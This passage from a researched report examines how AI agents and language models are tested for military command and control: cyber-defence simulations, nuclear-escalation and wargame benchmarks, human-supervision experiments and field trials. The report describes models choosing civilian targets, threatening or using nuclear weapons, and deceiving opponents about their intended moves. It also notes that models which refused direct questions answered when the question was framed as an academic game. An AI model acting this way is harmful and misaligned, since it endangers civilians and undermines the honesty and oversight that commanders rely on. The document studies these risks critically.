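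Chance also plays a large part. At each step KEEP's neural network gives every possible action a probability, and the program then picks one at random. The contest's test script fixes the random numbers that set up the network but not the ones behind KEEP's choices, so the same defender gets a different score each time. Rice and colleagues ran the same 100 episodes several times and compared two standard deviations, 59.39 points between repeats of one episode and 21.03 points between different episodes:

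59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) ≈ 0.889

Roughly 88.9 per cent of the variance in KEEP's scores (interval 71.6 to 99.8 per cent) comes from its own random choices and their consequences, and about 11 per cent comes from some episodes being harder than others. Even an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The top two entries on the contest's leaderboard were 4.65 points apart, so if their scores vary as much as KEEP's, another run could have reversed their order.

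The simulator deducts one point for every order to restore a machine, a penalty that the instructions' scoring tables leave out. These penalties make up 41.4 per cent of KEEP's losses and account for 40.3 points of H-MARL Expert's 50.89-point lead over KEEP. Most of that lead therefore comes from ordering fewer restorations, which doesn't necessarily mean that H-MARL Expert kept more intruders out.

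### Orders to a busy agent

The simulator accepts a new order only if the agent has no action in progress. Otherwise it discards the order without an error message and records that the agent slept during that step. For example, restoring a machine takes five steps, so if a supervisor orders the agent to restore a different machine at step two, the simulator discards the order. If a discarded order was to restore a machine, the team still loses the point.

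The organisers instruct agents to wait until they have finished what they are doing, and the simulator's maintainers say it works as intended. But the information an agent officially receives doesn't include whether it is busy. KEEP and H-MARL Expert get this from elsewhere in the software and wait. Dudman and Bull noticed the problem in 2025 and made their agents wait too.

The language model that Castro and colleagues tested was given input showing when it was busy, but its prompt didn't list sleep as an option. The researchers sorted its 499 explanations from one episode into groups. The theme of one group, which contained 101 explanations, was that a decoy was still being set up and the agent would run an analysis anyway. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator discards any such order if the agent is busy.

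A supervisor outside the team bypasses the agents' own checks. The supervisor that Rice and colleagues used was a scripted rule, not a person. It knew exactly which machines the attacker had compromised and ordered the responsible agent to restore them, leaving at least 32 steps between orders to the same agent. They tested it in two ways against the harsher attacker. In one it sent orders at any time, and in the other only when the agent was idle:

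| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Orders carried out, sent at any time | 60.5% | 35.8% |
| Orders carried out, sent only to idle agents | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Extra losses recovered, sent at any time | 48.7% | 14.0% |
| Extra losses recovered, sent only to idle agents | 67.3% | 58.7% |

"Extra losses" are the additional points a team loses against the harsher attacker compared with the standard one. More of the supervisor's orders to H-MARL Expert disappeared because its agents were busy 52.9 per cent of the time, compared with 38.5 per cent for KEEP's. Before Rice and colleagues discovered the fault, they had concluded from the figures of 48.7 and 14.0 per cent that H-MARL Expert was harder to direct. Once the supervisor waited, the gap shrank to about nine points and the margins of error overlapped. A C2 unit that used the earlier figures to choose between the two teams could have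 rejected H-MARL Expert for the wrong reason.

The fault also distorted a comparison between two styles of supervision. A similar rule sent orders as fast as it found targets, and agents carried out only 14.6 of its 77 orders per episode. It appeared much less effective than a rule that spaced out its orders. When both rules waited until agents were idle before sending orders, the faster one scored 162.9 points better.

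Supervision even seemed harmful against the standard attacker. When the supervisor could send orders at any time, H-MARL Expert scored 24.3 points lower than with no supervisor, although the supervisor knew exactly where the intruders were. The restorations helped, but the points deducted for orders, including discarded ones, outweighed what the restorations gained. The harm disappeared when the supervisor waited before sending orders.

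A reply from the agent, like the "will do" in the AICA design, would have exposed the fault at once. Rice and colleagues want the simulator to return an error when an agent is busy. Their results provide little evidence of how well people would supervise these teams, because a person would have to work out from unreliable alerts which machines the attacker controls.

*CybORG++* (2024) reports that an earlier contest, CAGE Challenge 2, also had faults: some of the defender's actions didn't work properly, the scoring counted only certain kinds of break-in, and the defender sometimes couldn't see an intrusion. Researchers had already used the contest's simulator widely.

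### Single models answering military questions

Military decisions are harder to score than network defence because they rarely have one correct answer. The simplest tests give a single model a situation and record its response.

COA-GPT, which Goecks and Waytowich published in 2024, is an early example. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes it as a test of whether language models can draft courses of action for a simulated operation. It measured how fast the models worked, how well their plans fitted the strategy and how they responded to a commander's input. But a plan that satisfies the commander can still fail against an enemy who expects it. Newer work includes the opponent. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) uses game theory and several agents to generate plans and match them against each other.

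Other tests focus on rules. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) has 519 questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations, and records how accurately models answer and how often they refuse. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use anonymised scenarios from past conflicts and forbid using the test for operations or tactical planning. A model must know a rule to follow it, but one that defines proportionality correctly in an exam may still ignore it during a long planning task.

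The largest recent test concerns nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varying which country the model was advising and how the situation was worded. Each model answered the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, for about 380,000 responses in total. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

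The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model chose to use nuclear force less than 2 per cent of the time. The average across models was 31 per cent when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that the difference isn't necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

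The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases they included both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A staff officer who asked only once couldn't tell that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

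The multiple-choice format makes these figures harder to interpret. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models picked it 19 per cent of the time, usually favouring a combination of options or added conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The study also has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether 8 or 23 per cent is high.

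Scale AI produced the test with CSIS. In Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), the company writes that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

Wording can matter as much as the choice of model. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models the same invented conflict over a resource called "oranium" and changes only the language of the prompt. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the question as a move in an academic game. A refusal in a safety test is therefore weak evidence that the model would refuse inside a planning tool, where the request might look like a simulation.

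### Interacting agents and civilian targets

Tests with several agents can show what happens when each decision changes the situation for the next one. In Drinkall's Red Lines benchmark, six agents running on the same language model each control an unnamed country in an air war. On each of 14 turns, every agent picks three actions from a list of 30 that includes diplomacy, cyber operations and strikes. Another program, the world model, then summarises what happened and starts the next turn.

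Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East:

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

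Civilian targets included hospitals, refugee camps and residential areas. Deliberately attacking them breaks the principle of distinction, the rule that forces may direct attacks only at military targets. Attacking dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations that serve both soldiers and civilians, is sometimes lawful. Six agents each taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4 per cent of the time. That rate is still alarming because the list named the targets openly, so an agent that picked "civilian hospital" had not mistaken it for a military target.

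Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on the average of three historical attacks. A bridge counts as 5 and a hospital as 210. The average number of expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. This is a good reason to test agents over many turns, since a model that behaves acceptably at the start of a crisis may not do so later.

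The average is a flawed measure of harm, though. A model that strikes one hospital has an average of 210. If it also strikes nine bridges, the average falls to 25.5, although more people would die. The number of strikes and the total expected deaths measure harm better.

Drinkall acknowledges that the list of actions may have encouraged aggression, because half of the options were attacks. The scenarios also had no random events or uncertain information, and no humans played them for comparison. The difference in civilian strikes per simulation was statistically significant only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The results are a reason not to use these models unmodified for targeting, but they don't show how often a military version would recommend an unlawful strike.

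### Wargames and escalation

Drinkall adapted the set-up from a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues that measured escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models in that study escalated at first, and that most occasionally took violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common than escalation. Jensen and colleagues describe another 2024 study, in which models in a US-China wargame could be more aggressive than human national-security experts given the same scenario. This comparison is valuable because so few of the other studies include people.

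*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed study of newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose its real action in secret. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the affected side was told.

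| Share of games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, after the model had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini's one all-out war was deliberate. Each model played only 14 times, counting both sides of a game against itself, so Claude's record of no all-out wars is weak reassurance. A model with a true rate of 19 per cent would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 14 independent games without an all-out war.

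These rates are much higher than in the multiple-choice test, where GPT-5.2 and the other models chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. This is partly because a game offers more chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2 per cent chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in about 28 per cent of them. The opponent, the deadlines and the need to win probably explain much of the rest of the difference. A model that passes a single-question test can therefore still behave dangerously in a long exchange with another agent.

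Deadlines seem to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. It won none of the games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Payne suggests that training may have discouraged models from conceding, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

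The models also misled each other. On average, they did what they had announced about 70 per cent of the time, but Gemini did so only half the time. Claude did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but usually went further than announced once the crisis turned nuclear. Deception made sense because the models were opponents, but it would be a serious problem in a team that divides its work by auction, which depends on honest bids.

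League and Dawson (2026) got a calmer result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* Their two AI players, Red and Blue, were nuclear powers with an old border dispute. They set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They found ways out of the crisis, even after League and Dawson gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

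One explanation for escalation is that models learn from texts full of deterrence theory and threats. League and Dawson propose that the game's objectives matter more, but they ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Running the same models many times with and without a goal, and with and without a list of moves, could help separate the two explanations. The answer matters for military use because a planning agent always has an objective. If objectives cause the escalation, the wording of a commander's order is a safety issue, and retraining the model won't be enough.

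### From a simulated score to an operation

Simulations are good at showing that a failure can happen. They can also show what causes it if researchers change only one thing between runs. Rice and colleagues, for example, identified the cause of the fault with busy agents by keeping the defenders, the attacker and the rule the same and changing only when the orders arrived.

A simulation score of −131 has no equivalent on an army's network, and weighting each kind of harm differently could change which teams score highest. A ranking would be useful if it predicted which team does better on a live network. As far as Rice and colleagues know, though, no defender in service learned its responses by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind KEEP, so the prediction can't yet be checked.

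The software also differs, because a headquarters would give a model its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues warn that each such system may behave differently from the basic model and needs its own tests. It could behave better or worse, because strict permissions can block some bad choices and live data can introduce new errors.

Wargames have a further problem when a language model also acts as referee. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that the model's words then determine both what a player attempts and what happens in the simulated world. Suppose an agent orders a blockade and the referee model generates a result in which the enemy backs down. The planners have learned what is plausible according to the model, which may have little to do with how the enemy would react. This applies less to Thunderforge's plan to run existing combat simulators, which calculate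 outcomes with formulas that specialists can inspect.

Matlin argues that wargames played by language models shouldn't inform plans, doctrine, policy or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. Until one exists, their proper use is to look for weaknesses in agents that influence decisions. For example, a staff could give its planning agent the same crisis with and without a deadline and see whether the deadline makes its advice more violent.

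## Experiments with human supervisors

Most of the simulations had no human supervisor, and Rice and colleagues used a script in place of one. The people in a C2 unit get busy, lose track of events and trust some sources more than others. Experiments with human participants can show how many machines a person can follow at once, how long a decision takes and how often someone accepts bad advice.

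### Workload and situation awareness

Workload is the demand a task makes on a person, compared with the attention that person has available. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. A supervisor might know where all ten of her drones are but not realize that one will run out of fuel before it gets home.

Both affect the span of control, the number of machines one person can handle. An older study from the US standards institute NIST, Scholtz, in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, looked at how long a person needs to intervene and how long it takes to understand the machine's situation first. In a simple model, the largest number of machines is

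n = 1 + N / (A + I)

N is how long a machine runs without help, A is how long the supervisor takes to regain awareness of its situation, and I is how long the supervisor takes to intervene. If a drone runs alone for five minutes and the supervisor needs 20 seconds to understand its situation and 10 seconds to redirect it, one person can handle 1 + 300/30 = 11 drones. If the supervisor needs 50 seconds to catch up, the number falls to 6. Both figures are optimistic because the formula assumes that two drones never need help at the same time.

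### Watching five vehicles and directing a hundred

Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, asked 24 people to watch between three and nine simulated self-driving vehicles in a suburb modelled on Coventry, England. The participants only had to spot vehicles that might need help and pass them to a separate remote operator. Their situation awareness was best with five vehicles, and they monitored best with five to seven.

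The supervisors took 13 seconds on average to respond, according to Highways News' *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, and did considerably worse with nine vehicles. With only three, some of them intervened too often. A C2 unit therefore can't assume that giving a supervisor fewer agents will always improve supervision. The Coventry traffic also involved no deliberate deception, which military supervisors would face from an enemy.

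In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied exercises from DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme in which one commander directed a mixed swarm of ground and air robots. Their estimates of the commander's workload, based on five components, often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions.

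The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person* reports that commanders rated their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. In the final exercise, with more than 100 vehicles, the commanders also wore sensors that fed an algorithm for estimating workload.

According to IEEE Spectrum, a later analysis found that commanders in a demanding urban exercise lasting several days were overloaded only 3 per cent of the time, and for brief periods. Even a brief overload could matter if a drone required a commander's input at that moment.

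The limits of five and 100 apply to different jobs. In Coventry, people had to judge each vehicle. The OFFSET commanders could direct dozens of robots with one decision by choosing a "play", a prepared tactic that the robots carried out together. They could also make small changes to the play. A C2 unit that has to approve individual requests from its agents has a job more like the one in Coventry, so the OFFSET result is little guide to how many requests the unit could handle. The OFFSET commanders had also trained for the role.

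### Twenty agents and one supervisor

If 20 agents each raise three requests an hour, one supervisor has at most one minute for each of the 60 requests, even with no other work to do.

In practice the supervisor has less, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes the same time to review, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

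W = ρs / 2(1 − ρ)

Here s is the review time and ρ is the share of the hour the supervisor is busy. With 45-second reviews, ρ is 0.75 and the average wait is about 68 seconds. With 54-second reviews, ρ is 0.9 and the average wait is about four minutes. With one-minute reviews, the supervisor never reliably catches up.

Whether a minute is enough depends on the request. The Coventry participants needed 13 seconds to decide whether a vehicle might be in trouble, while a US Air Force crew without AI tools took about ten minutes to choose a weapon for a target.

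Supervisors can save time by reviewing requests in batches. Suppose a supervisor spends one minute on each request, with 20 seconds to recall the situation and 40 seconds to judge the request. If the supervisor reviews ten related requests together, they need to recall the situation only once, so the batch takes 20 + 10 × 40 = 420 seconds, or seven minutes instead of ten. But if the batch fills steadily over ten minutes, a request waits about five minutes on average before the review begins. Batching can also make an unusual request easier to miss. After nine routine requests to move a jammer, the supervisor may not notice that the tenth would put it next to a hospital.

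Filtering saves the supervisor more time. If software approves routine requests and passes on only 15 of the 60 that arrive each hour, the supervisor has four minutes for each, but the other 45 go ahead without human review. If six of the 60 are dangerous and the filter catches five, the sixth will be among those 45, and a random check of five of them would find it only one time in nine. An enemy who learned the filter's definition of a routine request could also try to steer the agents towards harmful requests that fit it.

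A C2 unit can also delegate. If four lead agents each manage a group of five and each refer two requests an hour to the supervisor, the supervisor has only eight decisions to make an hour, with seven and a half minutes for each. However, the supervisor no longer sees disagreements within a group, so a lead agent may present a plan as settled even though two agents objected to it.

A second supervisor would allow two minutes per request instead of one without hiding any requests from the C2 unit, but would offset some of the reduction in staff that makes agent teams attractive. The extra time helps only if the agents carry out the supervisor's orders, which was impossible when the CAGE 4 simulator discarded instructions to busy agents.

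### DASH: battle managers with and without AI

The US Air Force has run a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, fight a simulated battle in Las Vegas. Software teams build AI tools for them over about two weeks. The first three experiments took place in 2025:

| | DASH 1, April | DASH 2, July | DASH 3, September |
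|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions are possible and permitted | Match weapons to targets | Draft courses of action |
| Reported speed | Decisions seven times faster | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
| Reported quality | Errors similar to people's | Errors similar to people's | 97% of the best tool's plans viable, against 48% of people's |

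The official accounts come from the public affairs office of an Air Force wing. They don't give the number of battle managers who took part or a margin of error, so outsiders can't tell how much of a difference is due to chance.

#### Order and speed

In DASH 1, US and Canadian battle managers worked through a scenario without the new tools and then through similar scenarios with them, according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Because the run without tools came first, some of the crews' improvement could have come from practice. Having half the crews start with the tools would have separated the effect of practice from that of the tools.

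The size of the speed-up in DASH 2 depends on what one counts. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put it at 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans and the tools about eight seconds to produce ten. By those figures, the tools were 120 times faster per set of plans and 400 times faster per plan.

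None of these figures includes the time a person needs to check the results. If a battle manager spent two minutes on each of the ten plans, checking them would take 20 minutes, which is longer than the crew needed to write three plans of its own. The crew would have more options but would not have saved any time.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Reading 6,000 solutions in an hour would leave a person 0.6 seconds for each, but the tools ranked their solutions, so nobody had to read them all. About 70 per cent of one company's solutions were valid, and at that rate 1,800 of 6,000 would be invalid. The ranking helps only if it puts the invalid solutions near the bottom, and the Air Force has not published a validity rate for the top-ranked solutions alone.

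#### Errors that are hard to see

In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the tools in DASH 2 were about as accurate as people. Claude was more cautious and told reporters that some of the plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor, which a tool might choose without accounting for cloud. A supervisor could easily miss this mistake, because the weapon would be the right choice on a clear day.

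DASH 3 had the most striking result. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool had a viability rate of 97 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for people. But this compares the best of several tools with the typical result for people. The Air Force evaluated the plans and hasn't said whether the judges knew which ones came from software.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) lists other reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately put the participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted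 all the data for its software beforehand. In the Air Force's model, drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

Another weakness of DASH 3 is that its simulation didn't fully include weather, which Claude had used to illustrate the errors in DASH 2. Staff introduced some effects by hand, such as a closed airfield. The score of 97 per cent is therefore poor evidence that the developers had fixed errors like the one with the infrared weapon.

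These results are about producing plans. To measure oversight, the Air Force would have to publish how often battle managers noticed bad machine-made plans and how often they rejected good ones. Its researchers collected workload data in DASH 2 and in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports the conclusion of the Air Force's lead scientist for the July experiment that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's attention, but it includes no workload figures.

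### Trusting advice too much or too little

Automation bias, or following a machine's advice when it should be rejected, is the opposite of algorithm aversion, or rejecting advice that should be followed. A supervisor who always approves or always rejects is useless as a check, so an experiment has to include both good and bad advice.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* and found that people with a little knowledge of AI were more prone to automation bias than people with a lot.

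*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) then repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

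In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials.

The first pair of figures understates how common automation bias was, because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. After adjusting for factors such as age and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. At the cadets' rate, a supervisor who received 12 bad recommendations would accept about one.

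The figures for rejected advice look too high. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following the AI only if they switched to its answer. Their total of 516 cadet trials is close to the number of all easy trials with AI advice:

236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524

Four of the nine conditions used AI advice. The total may include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer. A cadet who kept that answer would then count as rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that they can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is the more reliable finding.

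Training is a plausible reason for the difference, but the experiment doesn't prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and they scored higher than the public on knowledge of the subject. They also took the survey three years later. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52 per cent, little better than chance, and so had good reason to take advice. The original difference remained, though, after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the result suggests training could reduce automation bias, but that cadets' training probably isn't representative of the military as a whole.

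#### Strikes that might kill civilians

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close copy of a military targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was widest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias.

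This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers always defer to machines. But a preference for human advice doesn't show that people can tell good recommendations from bad ones. An officer who distrusts every machine recommendation will stop some unlawful strikes but reject some accurate warnings that civilians are present. Shereshevsky also stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

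The cadets, by contrast, changed their answers about equally often for human and AI advice. They may have cared less about the source because they were identifying aircraft rather than approving deaths. In an Australian Army Research Centre project, participants made moral decisions in realistic simulations, and the researchers concluded that people may sometimes give an AI's data no weight at all. In those cases, they would ignore an agent's warning even if it was correct and arrived in time.

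#### Explanations and interfaces

In the Israeli study, giving participants more detailed information removed the gap between human and machine advice. According to the abstract, explanations also led participants to evaluate the machine's recommendations more thoughtfully. A C2 unit would still want to know whether the extra approvals were correct, because a detailed explanation can also make a bad strike look better.

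The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when told that it was still being tested (4.6 per cent). An interface could show how much testing a tool has had next to each recommendation, as long as the label is accurate for the current conditions. For example, a tool tested only in clear weather shouldn't be labelled "extensively tested" when it is used under cloud.

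Some of the DASH 2 tools gave reasons for their rankings, which made battle managers more confident, but that helps only when the ranking is right. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the best designs make people check advice independently, and that explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. For instance, an interface for choosing weapons could show the cloud cover and ask the battle manager to confirm that the sensor will work.

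Coventry University reports that Bogg and Birrell's participants found clear, timely messages helpful but were distracted when there were too many. The university suggests audio or voice alerts as an alternative. Twenty agents that each explained every step would probably make supervision worse.

### Chains of tools and language-model agents

In May 2026 the Air Force came closer to testing a team of agents. Its MASH experiment linked three tools from different companies through an orchestrator. The first identified what was happening, the second matched forces to it and the third drafted courses of action. One battle manager said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that a week earlier the crew had taken 50 minutes to an hour to complete one task, and that with the tools they could complete five or six in that time. This is one officer's account, and the Air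 Force was still analysing the data.

Errors build up along a chain of tools, as they do over an agent's successive steps. If the tools' errors are independent, three tools that are each right 97 per cent of the time will all be right about 91 per cent of the time. If each is right 70 per cent of the time, all three will be right only about 34 per cent of the time. If the first tool misidentified a ship, a supervisor who saw only the final plan would have to work out the mistake from that plan.

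There is even less evidence on supervising language-model agents. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), a Brazilian Air Force project, studied a language-model decision aid with military analysts who volunteered. Such a study can help show whether the aid is useful to an analyst, but supervising several agents that exchange messages is a different task.

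Language-model agents also tend to give long explanations. An adult reads about 240 words a minute, so if each of the 60 requests in the earlier example came with a 200-word justification, reading it would take 50 seconds and leave 10 seconds for thinking. The supervisor wouldn't have time to open any of the evidence. An experiment could mix false justifications with true ones and vary the number of agents to see when people stop catching the false ones.

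### Fatigue, rank and combat

The cadets typically finished their survey in 12 minutes, and the DASH 2 practice runs lasted 45 minutes. At 60 requests an hour, a supervisor would receive 720 in a 12-hour shift. A supervisor who checks the first 20 carefully may not check the last 20 as carefully, especially if all the earlier ones were sound. Fatigue was recorded in the OFFSET exercises, which lasted several days, but a deployment is much longer.

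Rank is harder to reproduce in an experiment. The advice in the aircraft task came from an unnamed team member, and nobody senior was waiting for the answer. In a headquarters, a captain might have to reject a recommendation that a general has already seen and liked. Kahn and colleagues warn that an armed force's own procedures could lead staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, even if the individuals don't have that bias themselves. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

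The cadets took part for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course. The DASH organisers added time pressure, but the participants were in no physical danger. Fear doesn't necessarily make people defer to machines. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

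## Field trials and wartime use

Public evidence from real machines comes from staged company demonstrations, military trials and combat. In a demonstration, the company chooses the site, the target and which footage to release. In a trial, an armed force sets the task and can give the same one to several suppliers. In combat, an enemy is trying to make the system fail.

In announcements, the word "swarm" tends to cover any group of drones, whether they all follow one fixed plan, take orders from an orchestrator or negotiate with each other. Swarm Defense (2026), a Detroit company that grew out of a drone light-show business, sells software that lets one operator control thousands of drones without collisions. Drones in a light show must avoid each other, but none has to decide what the group does next.

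### Golden Horde and OFFSET

Engineers had built weapons that could coordinate their choice of targets in flight before language-model agents existed. In a December 2020 test for the US Air Force's Golden Horde programme, a fighter dropped two small glide bombs that could communicate with each other. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the bombs detected a jammer, but under their preloaded rules of engagement it wasn't the most important target, so they jointly selected two others. A mistake in loading the software kept the new target locations from reaching the navigation system, and both bombs flew to a fail-safe point instead. Later tests with more bombs went better.

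The bombs could act only within rules that people had loaded in advance, and the commander in DARPA's OFFSET exercises, which ended in 2021, chose from tactics that people had prepared. The goal of newer projects is for software to write the plan.

### Scout AI's test on a truck

In February 2026 Scout AI (2026), a Californian start-up, released a film of such a system at work. Its Fury Orchestrator directed a ground vehicle and several drones, one of which destroyed a truck. The company's account and Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, together give the sequence:

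1. A commander gave the system an objective in ordinary language.
2. A model with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, wrote a plan and submitted it to the commander for approval.
3. It then gave tasks to smaller models, of about 10 billion parameters, on the vehicle and the drones. These issued commands to the software that steers and flies the machines.
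4. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones. When one of them identified the truck, the orchestrator redirected the others and arranged the next steps.
5. One drone received clearance from the software and detonated its charge on impact. The orchestrator finished with a damage assessment.

The orchestrator can work with vehicles from different makers because it takes in each vehicle's documentation and writes instructions in the format that vehicle accepts. Scout AI says this requires no changes to the vehicle's flight or driving software.

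The two accounts seem to disagree about the human role. Scout AI says a human operator stayed in the loop "for supervision", while Jacobs writes that the strike happened without real-time human intervention. Both can be true if the approval gate came before the mission and the commander only watched after that. In US weapons policy terms, the commander would have been on the loop when the drone struck. No one had to confirm then that the drone had found the right truck.

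Jacobs calls each model an independent agent, but the test was one of central orchestration. The orchestrator assigned the tasks, and the smaller models decided how to carry them out. Neither account describes the smaller models negotiating over which drone should strike.

Scout AI did not say how many attempts came before the filmed one, or how often the drones identified the wrong object. It advertises the software for use with poor communications but did not describe any jamming in the test. If the truck was the only vehicle for miles, finding it was much easier than picking out a rocket launcher in traffic.

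Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the studies of automation bias among cadets, told WIRED that the United States needs to try such technology to stay competitive. He also warned that it is hard to verify that these models behave reliably and securely, since their civilian counterparts sometimes fail at tasks as simple as online shopping. Scout AI expected the system to need at least another year of development before deployment.

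### The 100-million-dollar orchestrator prize

The Pentagon wants to buy software of this kind so that any service member can give orders to drones and robot boats in plain English. Many of these vehicles still need a specially trained pilot each, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). On January 13, 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office for autonomous weapons under US Special Operations Command, opened a contest with up to $100 million in awards.

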